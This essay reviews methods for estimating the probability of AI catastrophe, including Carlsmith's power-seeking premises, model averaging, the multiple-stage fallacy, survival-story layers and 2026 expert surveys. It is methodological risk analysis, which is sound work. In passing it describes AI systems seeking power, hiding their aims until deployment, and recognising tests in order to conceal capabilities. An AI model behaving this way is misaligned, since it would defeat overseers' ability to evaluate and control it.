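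The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which opened near Geneva in 2008, raised the fear that it would create a black hole. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the case for its safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. In 2003 a group at CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, answered that any black hole would quickly evaporate. The next year a pioneer of the evaporation theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned a new analysis. Johnson also objects that all five members of the later safety group worked in CERN's own theory division, and that a senior CERN physicist called the outcome of such reviews a "foregone conclusion".

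Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the final argument would have to be. Suppose society would accept the collider if it caused no more than 1,000 deaths on average. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X | not A), would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a value without an argument, and nobody had provided one. The collider's years of harmless operation since then don't settle the dispute, because it would very probably have run without harm even if the risk had been one in a thousand.

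### Estimates of AI risk are not tiny

Doubt about the argument could only raise the estimate of risk from the colliders, because that estimate was so close to zero. Published estimates for AI range from well under 1% to over 90%, so doubt can raise or lower them.

A pessimist might have an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%. If they think the argument is 60% likely to be sound, and would otherwise put the chance at 5%, their overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 56%. An optimist might have an argument that puts the chance at 0.1%. If they think the argument is 80% likely to be sound, and would otherwise put the chance at 10%, their overall estimate is 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 2.08%. That is about twenty times the original figure, even though the optimist has more confidence in their argument than the pessimist has in theirs.

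Doubt brought the two estimates closer together. Most of the pessimist's 56% still comes from the original argument, but about 96% of the optimist's 2.08% comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the optimist's detailed reasoning now has little effect on the estimate. The table shows what happens when only P(X \| not A) changes.

| P(X \| not A) | Pessimist (90%, trusted 60%) | Optimist (0.1%, trusted 80%) |
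|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54.4% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 56% | 1.08% |
| 10% | 58% | 2.08% |
| 50% | 74% | 10.08% |

Nobody has a good way to decide how much to trust an argument. Nuño Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) gives reasons to put less trust in arguments for high estimates, such as 80% by 2070. People who worry about AI may look harder for arguments that it is dangerous and spread them more widely, and the arguments chain together imperfect concepts. A reader could accept all of this without being able to find a mistake in any particular argument. Similar pressures could favour low estimates, for example among people whose careers depend on building AI.

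A low estimate can be as confident as a high one. Max Harms makes this point in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026), a reply to a blogger who had criticised others for being too sure of doom and whose own estimate was 2.6%. Harms thinks the blogger's evidence should have led to a higher figure. A probability near zero rules out nearly as much as a probability near one, and it needs a similarly trustworthy argument.

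A forecaster can avoid choosing a level of trust by publishing P(X | A) and stating the condition. A contributor to the online discussion *How can one rationally have very high or very low* estimates of AI risk prefers forecasts "conditional on no near-term giant surprises", partly because policymakers need to compare the effects of different policies. Stating the condition makes clear what the argument covers, but a policymaker still has to decide how likely a giant surprise is.

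### What to expect if the argument fails

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the same problem with an election forecast in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Suppose a statistical model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That is the confidence inside the argument, but the confidence outside it should be much lower, because the chance of a programming error or a swapped label is far greater than one in a billion.

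Alexander argues that if the evidence behind the model's figure turns out to be faulty, the estimate should move back towards 50%, even if the error could just as easily have made the figure too low. Before seeing any evidence, a person would have given the incumbent about a 50% chance, and only strong evidence justifies moving far from that. This suggests that P(X | not A) is roughly what a person would have believed without the argument. Someone who is 99% sure that cosmic rays prove a collider safe can therefore divide their earlier estimate of the danger by about a hundred, but not by a billion billion.

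In a lottery, by contrast, doubt about the argument barely changes the estimate. A player with one ticket out of a billion has a one in a billion chance of winning, and even if someone has rigged the draw, the cheat is no more likely to favour this player than any other. Ord and colleagues give a similar answer to the worry that their method would forbid every action. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world by some unknown route, but so might holding on to it, and the two possibilities cancel out.

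The objection that errors could go either way does hold for estimates in the middle. If an argument puts the risk at 10% and a reader is 70% confident in the argument, the overall estimate is 7.6% when P(X | not A) is 2%, and 16% when it is 30%. Many published estimates of AI risk fall in this middle range, so doubt about the arguments behind them is not by itself a reason to be more or less worried.

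Unlike elections, AI catastrophe has no natural starting point for an estimate. Someone who starts from the record of past technologies, none of which has killed everyone, will choose a very low value for P(X | not A). Someone who starts from what has happened to other animals since humans became more capable than them will choose a much higher one. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the formula provides no way to choose between them.

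Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, seems to think the danger would remain high even if he were wrong about something. In a podcast, he compared alignment to building a first rocket, where an engineer's mistake does not usually make the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), replies that Yudkowsky is an outside critic giving reasons why the rocket will fail, rather than the engineer, and that if some of those reasons are wrong, the rocket's chances improve.

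Pope is right about mistakes in the case for doom, unless someone was already almost certain of doom before considering any of the evidence. Yudkowsky's comparison applies instead to the developers' argument that their plan will work, where a mistake makes failure more likely. Specifying which argument A refers to would remove much of the confusion.

A commenter on Harms's essay offers another explanation of Yudkowsky's confidence. Many researchers know of no alignment method they expect to work, yet are much less pessimistic than he is. The commenter thinks they place substantial hope in "unknown unknowns", and that Yudkowsky is right not to. If so, the two sides could agree about every known method and differ mainly over what to expect from future discoveries.

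*Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, objects to writers who give a surprising claim a probability of about 1% without significant new evidence, then argue that even 1% is alarming because the stakes are so high. The 10% for P(X | not A) in the optimist's calculation above could have been chosen in this way. The objection is fair, but the optimist would also need a reason to choose a value of 0.01%.

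In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), Holden Karnofsky points out that people who avoid extreme probabilities whenever they feel unsure may end up with probabilities for mutually exclusive events that add up to more than 1. Suppose an analyst considers 60 ways the world might end, only one of which can happen, and gives each a 2% probability because the argument against it might be wrong. The total is 120%. The analyst therefore can't default to a moderate number for every possibility and has to divide the doubt among them, which requires some view of which are more plausible.

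Choosing a value is hard partly because "not A" covers every way the argument might be wrong, including ways that nobody has thought of. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, calls one source of this difficulty state-space uncertainty, or doubt about whether the list of possible outcomes is complete, and argues that it affects any estimate of AI doom. Engineers face the same problem when they assess safety arguments. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), even the simplest argument, with one piece of evidence for one claim, requires a separate judgement about how believable the claim is if the evidence fails. The method can record ignorance separately from belief, but someone still has to make that judgement.

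### Averaging over several models

An analyst can make "not A" less mysterious by naming some of the alternatives. If M₁, M₂ and so on are rival models, exactly one of which is right, the formula becomes a weighted average:

P(X) = P(X | M₁) × P(M₁) + P(X | M₂) × P(M₂) + …

The weights are the analyst's credences in the models and must add up to 1. One of them should belong to "none of these".

Suppose an analyst is weighing the dispute over whether good behaviour carries over to stronger AI systems. The analyst gives a 50% weight to a model in which it does, with a 2% chance of catastrophe, and a 30% weight to a model in which it does not, with a 60% chance. The remaining 20% goes to "none of these", with a 10% chance. The weighted average is 0.01 + 0.18 + 0.02, or 21%, though none of the three possibilities gives a figure near that. If experiments later settled the dispute, the analyst's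 estimate would jump to about 2% or 60%. The 21% is therefore a sensible basis for a bet today, but a poor description of what the analyst expects to believe in ten years.

The type of average can matter as much as the models. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, combined many possible worlds using the geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and takes a root, and put the risk at about 1.6%. A commenter argued that this is the wrong way to combine them into one credence, and that the figure might be 9.65%. The commenter is right if the purpose is to set fair betting odds. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, with risks of 50% and 0.5%. Out of 200 cases split evenly between them, about 50 would end in catastrophe in the first world and fewer than one in the second, so the overall risk is about 25%, while the geometric mean is 5%.

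Karnofsky proposes weighting models by how precise they are. The models estimate the value of an action, not the probability of an event. If their errors are independent and follow bell curves, each model's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. Suppose a rough calculation values an investment at $50, give or take $40, while the investor's poor record with similar deals suggests $0, give or take $20. The second estimate gets four times the weight, so the combined value is $10. A very imprecise model would have almost no influence, whatever figure it gave.

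Karnofsky's method would let an analyst nearly ignore a speculative argument for a 90% risk from AI. If the analyst instead weighted each estimate by credence, a 10% credence in that argument would add 9 percentage points to the average. Precision weights make sense when several models are imperfect measurements of the same quantity, as with the investment. Threat models are more often rival accounts of how the world works, and a dangerous account can be vague and still have a 10% chance of being true.

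### When a second argument helps

Any argument could be wrong, but adding more arguments can reduce the chance that all of them fail. Ord and colleagues praise the 2008 analysis of black holes for having several layers. The first is that any black hole would evaporate. If that is wrong, a black hole would probably keep its electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped black holes made by cosmic rays, and its survival would be evidence of safety. If that is wrong too, either a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

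*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls arguments "alternative" when each supports the claim by itself, and "complementary" when each covers only part of it. For example, an engineer might use both tests and a mathematical proof to support the claim that software is fit for use. If the tests turn out to be worthless, the proof still supports the claim. When a complementary argument fails, part of the claim is left unsupported.

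Suppose the optimist finds a second argument for the 0.1% figure that is also 80% reliable, and that either argument alone would be enough to support the figure. If the arguments fail independently, both fail 4% of the time, and the overall estimate drops from 2.08% to about 0.5%. If they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, both fail about 11% of the time, and the estimate drops only to about 1.2%.

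Arguments about AI often share assumptions, so *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* warns against simply counting the arguments on each side. For example, a developer might argue both that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe and that it has no inclination to. Both arguments depend on test results, and both would fail if the model recognised the tests and hid what it could do. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests, such as limits on what the system can physically reach, would be more useful than another set of tests.

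Outside critics can also help find shared assumptions. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team try to estimate a risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with repeated rounds of criticism. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI companies have outsiders attack their safety cases.

### No argument can check itself

The value of P(A) also comes from an argument that might be wrong. An analyst could estimate the chance of this with another argument, but that one might be wrong too, and so on without end. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully allow for its own failure. An argument can allow for the failure of one of its parts, as the black hole analysis does, but only another argument can assess the whole.

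The pessimist should correct the estimate for doubt about the argument only once. The original 60% trust in the argument was supposed to include every reason for distrusting it, including doubts about the pessimist's own judgement. Trusting the corrected figure of 56% only 60%, and again falling back on 5%, would count the same doubt twice and lower the estimate to about 36%. Another round would give 23%, and further rounds would bring the estimate ever closer to 5%.

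Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, gives the general reason. Someone unsure which probability is right should act on the average of the candidates, weighted by how likely each is to be right. Anyone who used a different figure could be led into bets they were sure to lose. Suppose the pessimist thinks it equally plausible that the argument deserves 40% or 80% trust. These give overall estimates of 39% and 73%, which average 56%, the same as before. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) goes further, concluding that probabilities of probabilities add nothing to the analysis of uncertainty.

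An average probability is enough for a single bet, but it seems insufficient for AI risk because it hides how easily the estimate might change. Someone who wavers between 40% and 80% has more to gain from checking the argument than someone settled on 60%. A government deciding whether to wait for more research would want to know which of these people was advising it.

The regress may also be less of a mathematical problem than it looks. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) conjectures that if people start with no view about which probabilities are right and keep adding levels of confidence about confidence, their answers converge. Small-scale simulations were consistent with this. But the conjecture assumes a fixed list of possible events, so it doesn't help with a threat missing from the list.

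Ord and colleagues similarly tested their own method by supposing a 90% chance that it is wrong and that people should take published estimates at face value. Even then, the one-in-a-billion estimate in their first example rises to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the published figure. The optimist can run the same test on AI risk. If there is a 90% chance that the optimist's 0.1% needs no correction and a 10% chance that the corrected figure of 2.08% is right, the estimate is about 0.3%, three times what the optimist's argument gave.

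## Does multiplying the steps of a scenario give a reliable number?

Analysts often estimate the chance of a catastrophe by breaking a scenario into steps, giving each step a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. Quantitative models of cyber risk use this method. So does *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), the best-known detailed estimate of the risk that AI systems will take power from humanity. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

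### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's threat model starts with AI systems that beat the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or hacking. These systems also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so such a system might seek it even if nobody intended it to. Carlsmith asked how likely this is to end in an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes all the earlier premises are true.

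| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
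| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The incentives to build systems that plan might be weak if collections of specialised tools could do most jobs as well. Carlsmith was particularly unsure how hard it would be to build safe systems. Training against visible power-seeking might remove most of it, but a system might also hide its aims until people had deployed it. Damage of $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning before damage reached that level. If it did, he thought the outlook would be dire, but people might still recover control.

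Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and asked readers to treat it as tentative. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. When he assigned low and then high probabilities to every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%.

In May 2022 he raised the estimate to above 10%, apparently without publishing new values for the premises. Small changes to several premises could account for the increase. Raising each 65% to 75%, each 40% to 46%, and the 80% to 92% gives 10.4%.

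Open Philanthropy also asked other researchers to review the report. According to *Dissolving AI Risk*, ten reviews included the reviewer's own probabilities, and none significantly changed the structure. The reviewers' median estimate was about 9%, but their estimates varied widely, and a few reviewers were reluctant to accept the breakdown. The shared structure is weak evidence that Carlsmith chose the right premises, because the reviewers started from his breakdown.

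### Why the product may be too low

Multiplying the steps is valid because the chance that several things all happen equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people tend to multiply the wrong numbers, a problem he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy".

The main example in *Multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first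 looked, so his chance at each later stage should be higher than 50%. Silver's numbers didn't account for this, though one surprising win can't refute a 2% forecast.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's rule that a forecaster judging a later stage must imagine a world where every earlier stage has happened. Yudkowsky had accused Kaufman of breaking this rule when estimating whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that all the probabilities were already conditional. Readers can't easily settle such a dispute, because a list of percentages looks the same whether or not the forecaster actually imagined those worlds.

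Carlsmith's probabilities are also conditional, but the worlds they depend on are hard to imagine. Participants in a later workshop on his argument noticed that safe systems could be much harder to build in several quite different worlds. In one, careful developers have built safe systems anyway and use them for defence while a reckless competitor deploys a dangerous one. In another, every system is unsafe and nobody notices. Anyone estimating the chance of $1 trillion in damage has to average over all of these worlds.

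AI systems now plan for hours and break into well-secured networks, so Carlsmith's first premise looks much more likely than the 65% he gave it in 2021. Changing it to 95% and leaving the others unchanged raises the product to 7.5%. The other premises already assumed that people could build such systems, so their probabilities need not change just because this came true. But Carlsmith took some comfort from having 50 years to work on alignment. If the systems arrive decades early, his 40% for the difficulty of building safe ones should probably rise too.

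A second problem is that people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If a forecaster never gives any step more than 90%, their estimate can't exceed about 35% for a ten-step scenario or 12% for a twenty-step one, however strong the evidence. Someone could therefore make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

The product also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts that this makes his figure a lower bound, even for power-seeking AI. Researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system too limited to meet his definition might still seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He did not count catastrophes in which people use AI against other people.

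Nate Soares, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky, thinks that survival requires many things to go right. Many groups are trying to build advanced AI, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, so someone would have to build a safe system and then use it to remove the danger from the others. If survival required four things, each with a 70% chance, humanity would have only a 24% chance. Multiplying makes the risk look high here because survival, rather than catastrophe, needs every step to succeed. Soares's list could be incomplete in the same way as Carlsmith's, though, since people might survive without meeting every condition on it.

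### Why the product may be too high

Readers of a scenario can also overlook how many things have to happen. People sometimes judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how likely it was that a flood in North America would drown over a thousand people. Their subjects rated the flood more likely when the question named an earthquake in California as the cause, although every such flood is also a flood in North America.

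In reply to the multiple-stage objection, Carlsmith raises the worry that a forecaster who uses only two or three premises, or guesses the final answer directly, may overlook conditions that a longer list would reveal. His premise that power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power could be divided into three: the systems gain enough resources to threaten everyone, governments fail to act together in time, and no later effort restores control. Their product would equal his 40% if each had a probability of about 74%. A forecaster who gave each 60% instead would lower the overall estimate from 5.1% to 2.8%.

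To check whether the number of premises had affected his answer, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three. He put the probability that people would be able to build the systems at 65%, that safe ones would be much harder to build at 35%, and that the unsafe ones would cause an existential catastrophe at 20%. The product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate. He also restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got a matching answer. But he had tried to make the numbers consistent, and he conceded that he was used to thinking with the six premises. A better test would give the different versions to people who hadn't seen any of them before.

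Carlsmith also doubted the scenario more generally. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his numbers, so it is harder for a reader who shares these doubts to correct the 5% without counting them twice.

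### Ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster who writes "40%" may be unsure whether the right figure is 10% or 70%. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist, argues that such doubt matters a great deal when an estimate has several steps. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people invent artificial general intelligence (AGI). The fund had said an estimate as low as 3% would substantially change its priorities.

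The economist surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, using a modified version of Carlsmith's premises. The questions assumed that someone invents AGI, had no 2070 deadline, and separated accidents from deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control.

The essay then used the whole spread of answers instead of the averages. The method picks a possible value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each repetition gives a possible world with its own level of risk, and in more than half of these worlds the risk was below 3%. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

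A simpler example has the same pattern. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and an analyst thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If these uncertainties are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations.

| Steps with probability 0.9 | Number of cases | Risk of catastrophe in each |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
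| None | 1 | 0.1% |

Seven of the eight cases have a risk below 10%, because a single low value makes the product small. The average over all eight is 12.5%, and over half of that comes from the one dangerous case. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 3.2%. So the essay is right that an analyst can have a fairly high average risk and still think the world is probably low-risk.

The result changes if the uncertainties are correlated. Suppose all three probabilities depend on one unknown fact, such as whether good behaviour carries over to stronger systems, and are either all 0.1 or all 0.9. The risk is then 0.1% in half the cases and 72.9% in the other half. The average rises to 36.5%, nearly three times as high, although the analyst is as unsure about each step as before.

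This restates Yudkowsky's point about conditional probabilities. The analyst initially gives the first step a 50% chance. If it happens, the fact behind all three steps is probably unfavourable, so the second step has an 82% chance. If that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 gives 36.5%, whereas using 50% for all three steps would give 12.5%.

Carlsmith's premises are probably correlated to some extent. For example, if governments and companies cooperate badly, AI is more likely to cause $1 trillion of damage and people are less likely to recover afterwards. The essay's survey results may reflect this correlation. Respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average estimates for each step gave 18.7%. Among the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The economist thought the two methods roughly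 agreed. But if some respondents were pessimistic about every step and others were optimistic about every step, multiplying the averages would give too low a figure, as in the example. Respondents may also have thought of routes to catastrophe that the steps left out.

### Which average matters for a decision?

Someone who has to act on these numbers needs the ordinary average. An insurer covering eight ships, one for each case in the table, should expect to lose one, since the eight risks add up to 1. If it set its prices by the geometric mean, it would collect only about a quarter of its expected payout.

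The essay borrowed its method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. That question depends on the share of low results, so it is right to look at the whole range and not just the average. Suppose the number of other civilisations in the galaxy is equally likely to be zero or a million. The average is half a million, yet there is a 50% chance that humanity is alone. With AI, by contrast, each possible world already has a probability of catastrophe, and averaging those probabilities gives the overall chance.

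The essay's approach also has the odd consequence that knowing less about the steps can lower the estimated risk. If the analyst knew that each of the three steps had a probability of exactly 0.5, the risk would be 12.5%. If each probability were instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the ordinary average would still be 12.5%, but the geometric mean would fall to 3.2%. The effect reverses if survival, rather than catastrophe, requires three steps. The risk is then above 90% in seven of the eight possible combinations, so the same uncertainty raises the estimate.

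The geometric mean is also very sensitive to confident answers. A single answer of 0% would make the mean zero, and 100% has infinite odds, so the economist changed such answers to 1% and 99%. An answer of 99.9% stayed unchanged, so it counted as more certain than an answer of 100%. The essay says this made little difference to the results of its main method, but there was no natural reason to choose 1% over 0.1%.

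A narrower claim in the essay holds up better. If most possible worlds are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous, it is valuable to find out which kind this is. In the three-step example, learning that one step had a probability of 0.1 would lower the estimate from 12.5% to 2.5%, and learning that it was 0.9 would raise it to 22.5%. The essay recommends spending less on refining the average and more on questions that would separate the dangerous worlds from the safe ones, such as whether alignment turns out to be easy. It also denies that a 1.6% risk is negligible. The economist would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation carried that risk of death.

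### One fixed structure

*Dissolving AI Risk* varied the numbers but kept one structure, in which every step has to happen for a catastrophe to occur. It therefore addressed parameter uncertainty but largely left model uncertainty aside. The essay says that its results hold only under "quite specific structural assumptions" and that structural uncertainty deserves its own essay.

One critic argued that this limitation undermines the headline, because a model in which a catastrophe needs a long chain of steps will produce many low-risk worlds. The critic thought a fairer analysis would give some weight to models with several routes to catastrophe. The economist replied that the essay covered only one type of catastrophe, but accepted that some of its wording had been too strong. He or she also thought that other model structures might lower the risk of that type. For example, if AI were easy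 to misuse deliberately, misuse might cause a catastrophe before any system escaped control. The overall danger from AI would still be higher than 1.6% in that case.

Suppose there are six separate routes to catastrophe, each with three steps like those in the table, and all the doubts are independent. The chance that none of the six is in its dangerous case is (7/8)⁶, or 45%. In the other 55% of cases, at least one route has a 72.9% risk. With only one route, the chance of being in the dangerous case was 12.5%. The essay's conclusion therefore depends on the structure it assumes, which its statistics cannot test. The example doesn't show that the true risk is high, because real routes would overlap and nobody knows how many there are.

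A team of modellers later turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive program. Users set a probability for each premise, choose how uncertain they are about those probabilities, and compare their answers with the reviewers'. With Carlsmith's original numbers, the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75% as the chosen uncertainty increases, while the mean hardly changes. The program treats the uncertainties about different premises as independent, which its builders admit is probably wrong.

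Users can also decide how much weight to give Carlsmith's premises compared with broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of technological upheaval came true and what happened to other species when humans became more capable. This works much like the formula for doubt about a whole argument. Participants in the workshop on the model suggested weighting the two equally. They also found $1 trillion in damage an awkward step, because AI might gain power legally or through quiet manipulation without first causing any visible disaster. Fixing that problem would require a different model, since changing the sliders can't do it.

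The program is still useful because it makes people state where they disagree. Jackson and colleagues found that analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually express uncertainty through narrative or several scenarios, and seldom through explicit probabilities. The program's builders cite an earlier dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off California, in which a similar model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. Those organisations could study the platforms, whereas people who disagree about superintelligence may agree on where they differ and still have no way to settle it.

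### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin by asking how humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. They describe four main ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
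- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy humanity.

They treat these as four layers of protection, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each layer's chance of working is 90%, the result is 0.01%, and if it is 10%, the result is 66%. Multiplying therefore turns disagreements about each layer into much larger disagreements about the result.

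Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to explain how humanity survives, because it is easy to call every story of destruction speculative. They argue that the risk is hard to push below 5%. To get it that low, someone who is 80% sure that one of the plateaus will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful must also be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if AI did become that powerful. This is a useful challenge to people who dismiss the risk, though 75% confidence in a safeguard is not absurd. The argument also covers thousands of years, so a 5% risk would not mean a 5% chance in the next decade.

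The philosopher Marco Grossi replied in January 2025 that the layers depend on one another. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if some of the AI is aligned. If half of the possible methods of oversight need aligned AI, a failure of alignment rules out those methods. The chance that oversight works then falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi then divides the methods into three equal groups: one that needs aligned AI, one that needs a ban on research, and one that needs neither. If the other layers have failed, only the last group can still work, which raises the chance of destruction to 10.4%.

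This criticism applies only if the original 50% was a default. Cappelen and colleagues defined each figure as the chance that a layer works after the earlier ones have failed, so anyone who had thought that situation through would already have allowed for the loss of aligned AI. But a person who writes 50% because they have no idea probably hasn't. Grossi's own figures also depend on whether he divides the methods into two groups or three, and he acknowledges that assigning equal chances in this way is controversial.

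Both sides make a calculation error, though neither error affects the main arguments. Cappelen and colleagues describe a pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, and report a risk of destruction between about 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%. Grossi calls the rise from 6.25% to 9.4% an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.

Grossi also considers adding a fifth layer for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If this layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it turns out to contain four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%. He concludes that nobody can give the layer a sensible number. That may be too strong, because a person could keep the total at 50% by giving each possibility about 16%. But no evidence supports the 50%, so the final estimate still includes a guess.

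Even trying to build one layer could damage another. Grossi imagines that an AI accident leads governments to cut research funding, but a powerful system arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself. By then, oversight methods are out of date. He compares this with nuclear power, where he thinks the reaction to accidents slowed the development of safer reactors and left operators with older ones. A forecaster who estimates the chance of oversight "if there is no ban" has to consider both the case where nobody tried to ban the research and the case where people tried and failed.

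Dung, another philosopher who commented on the paper, objects that it may miss ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AI systems with different goals might stop one another from taking control, even if people could not oversee any of them. Dung proposes listing both stories of destruction and stories of survival. Either list may be incomplete, so the stories of destruction give a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe and the stories of survival give an upper bound.

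In their published response to four commentaries, which did not include Grossi's, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their estimate is an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare their approach to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might not, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. A good list will miss very little. People can write such a list because they have seen friends miss many parties, but nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence.

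Dung's bounds allow for missing stories, but they can still be wrong if the probabilities behind them are wrong. Carlsmith's figure could be too high if he gave his premises too much credence, and the figure from survival stories could be too low if failures tend to come together, as Grossi argues. Dung suggests catching some of these mistakes by comparing one person's two bounds. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is flawed. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10% by 2070, but also gave each of the four survival layers a 50% chance, would fail this test, because the layers would give a total of only 6.25% for every AI route over thousands of years. The test requires both figures to refer to the same outcome, however. Carlsmith counts any permanent loss of human power that ruins humanity's prospects, while Cappelen and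 colleagues leave out futures in which AI rules but people still run their own lives.

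## How far apart are expert estimates, and can anyone show which are right?

A single analyst's estimate can be wrong in ways the analyst can't see, so researchers also ask many people the same question. In a 2023 study, after weeks of discussing each other's arguments, one group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and another put it at 0.12%. Estimates from different surveys can appear to differ even more, partly because the surveys ask about different outcomes and dates.

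### Expert panels in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong measured record on short-term questions. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years.

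The answers depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of catastrophe:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
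|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimate by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030. Two experts who give very different figures for the same date may therefore agree about how dangerous advanced AI is and disagree only about when it will arrive. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before deaths reached 10% of humanity.

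The panel gave much higher probabilities to smaller disasters. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, the median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters have given much lower estimates than experts for human extinction, but their median for this smaller event was slightly higher. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how severe an AI disaster could be.

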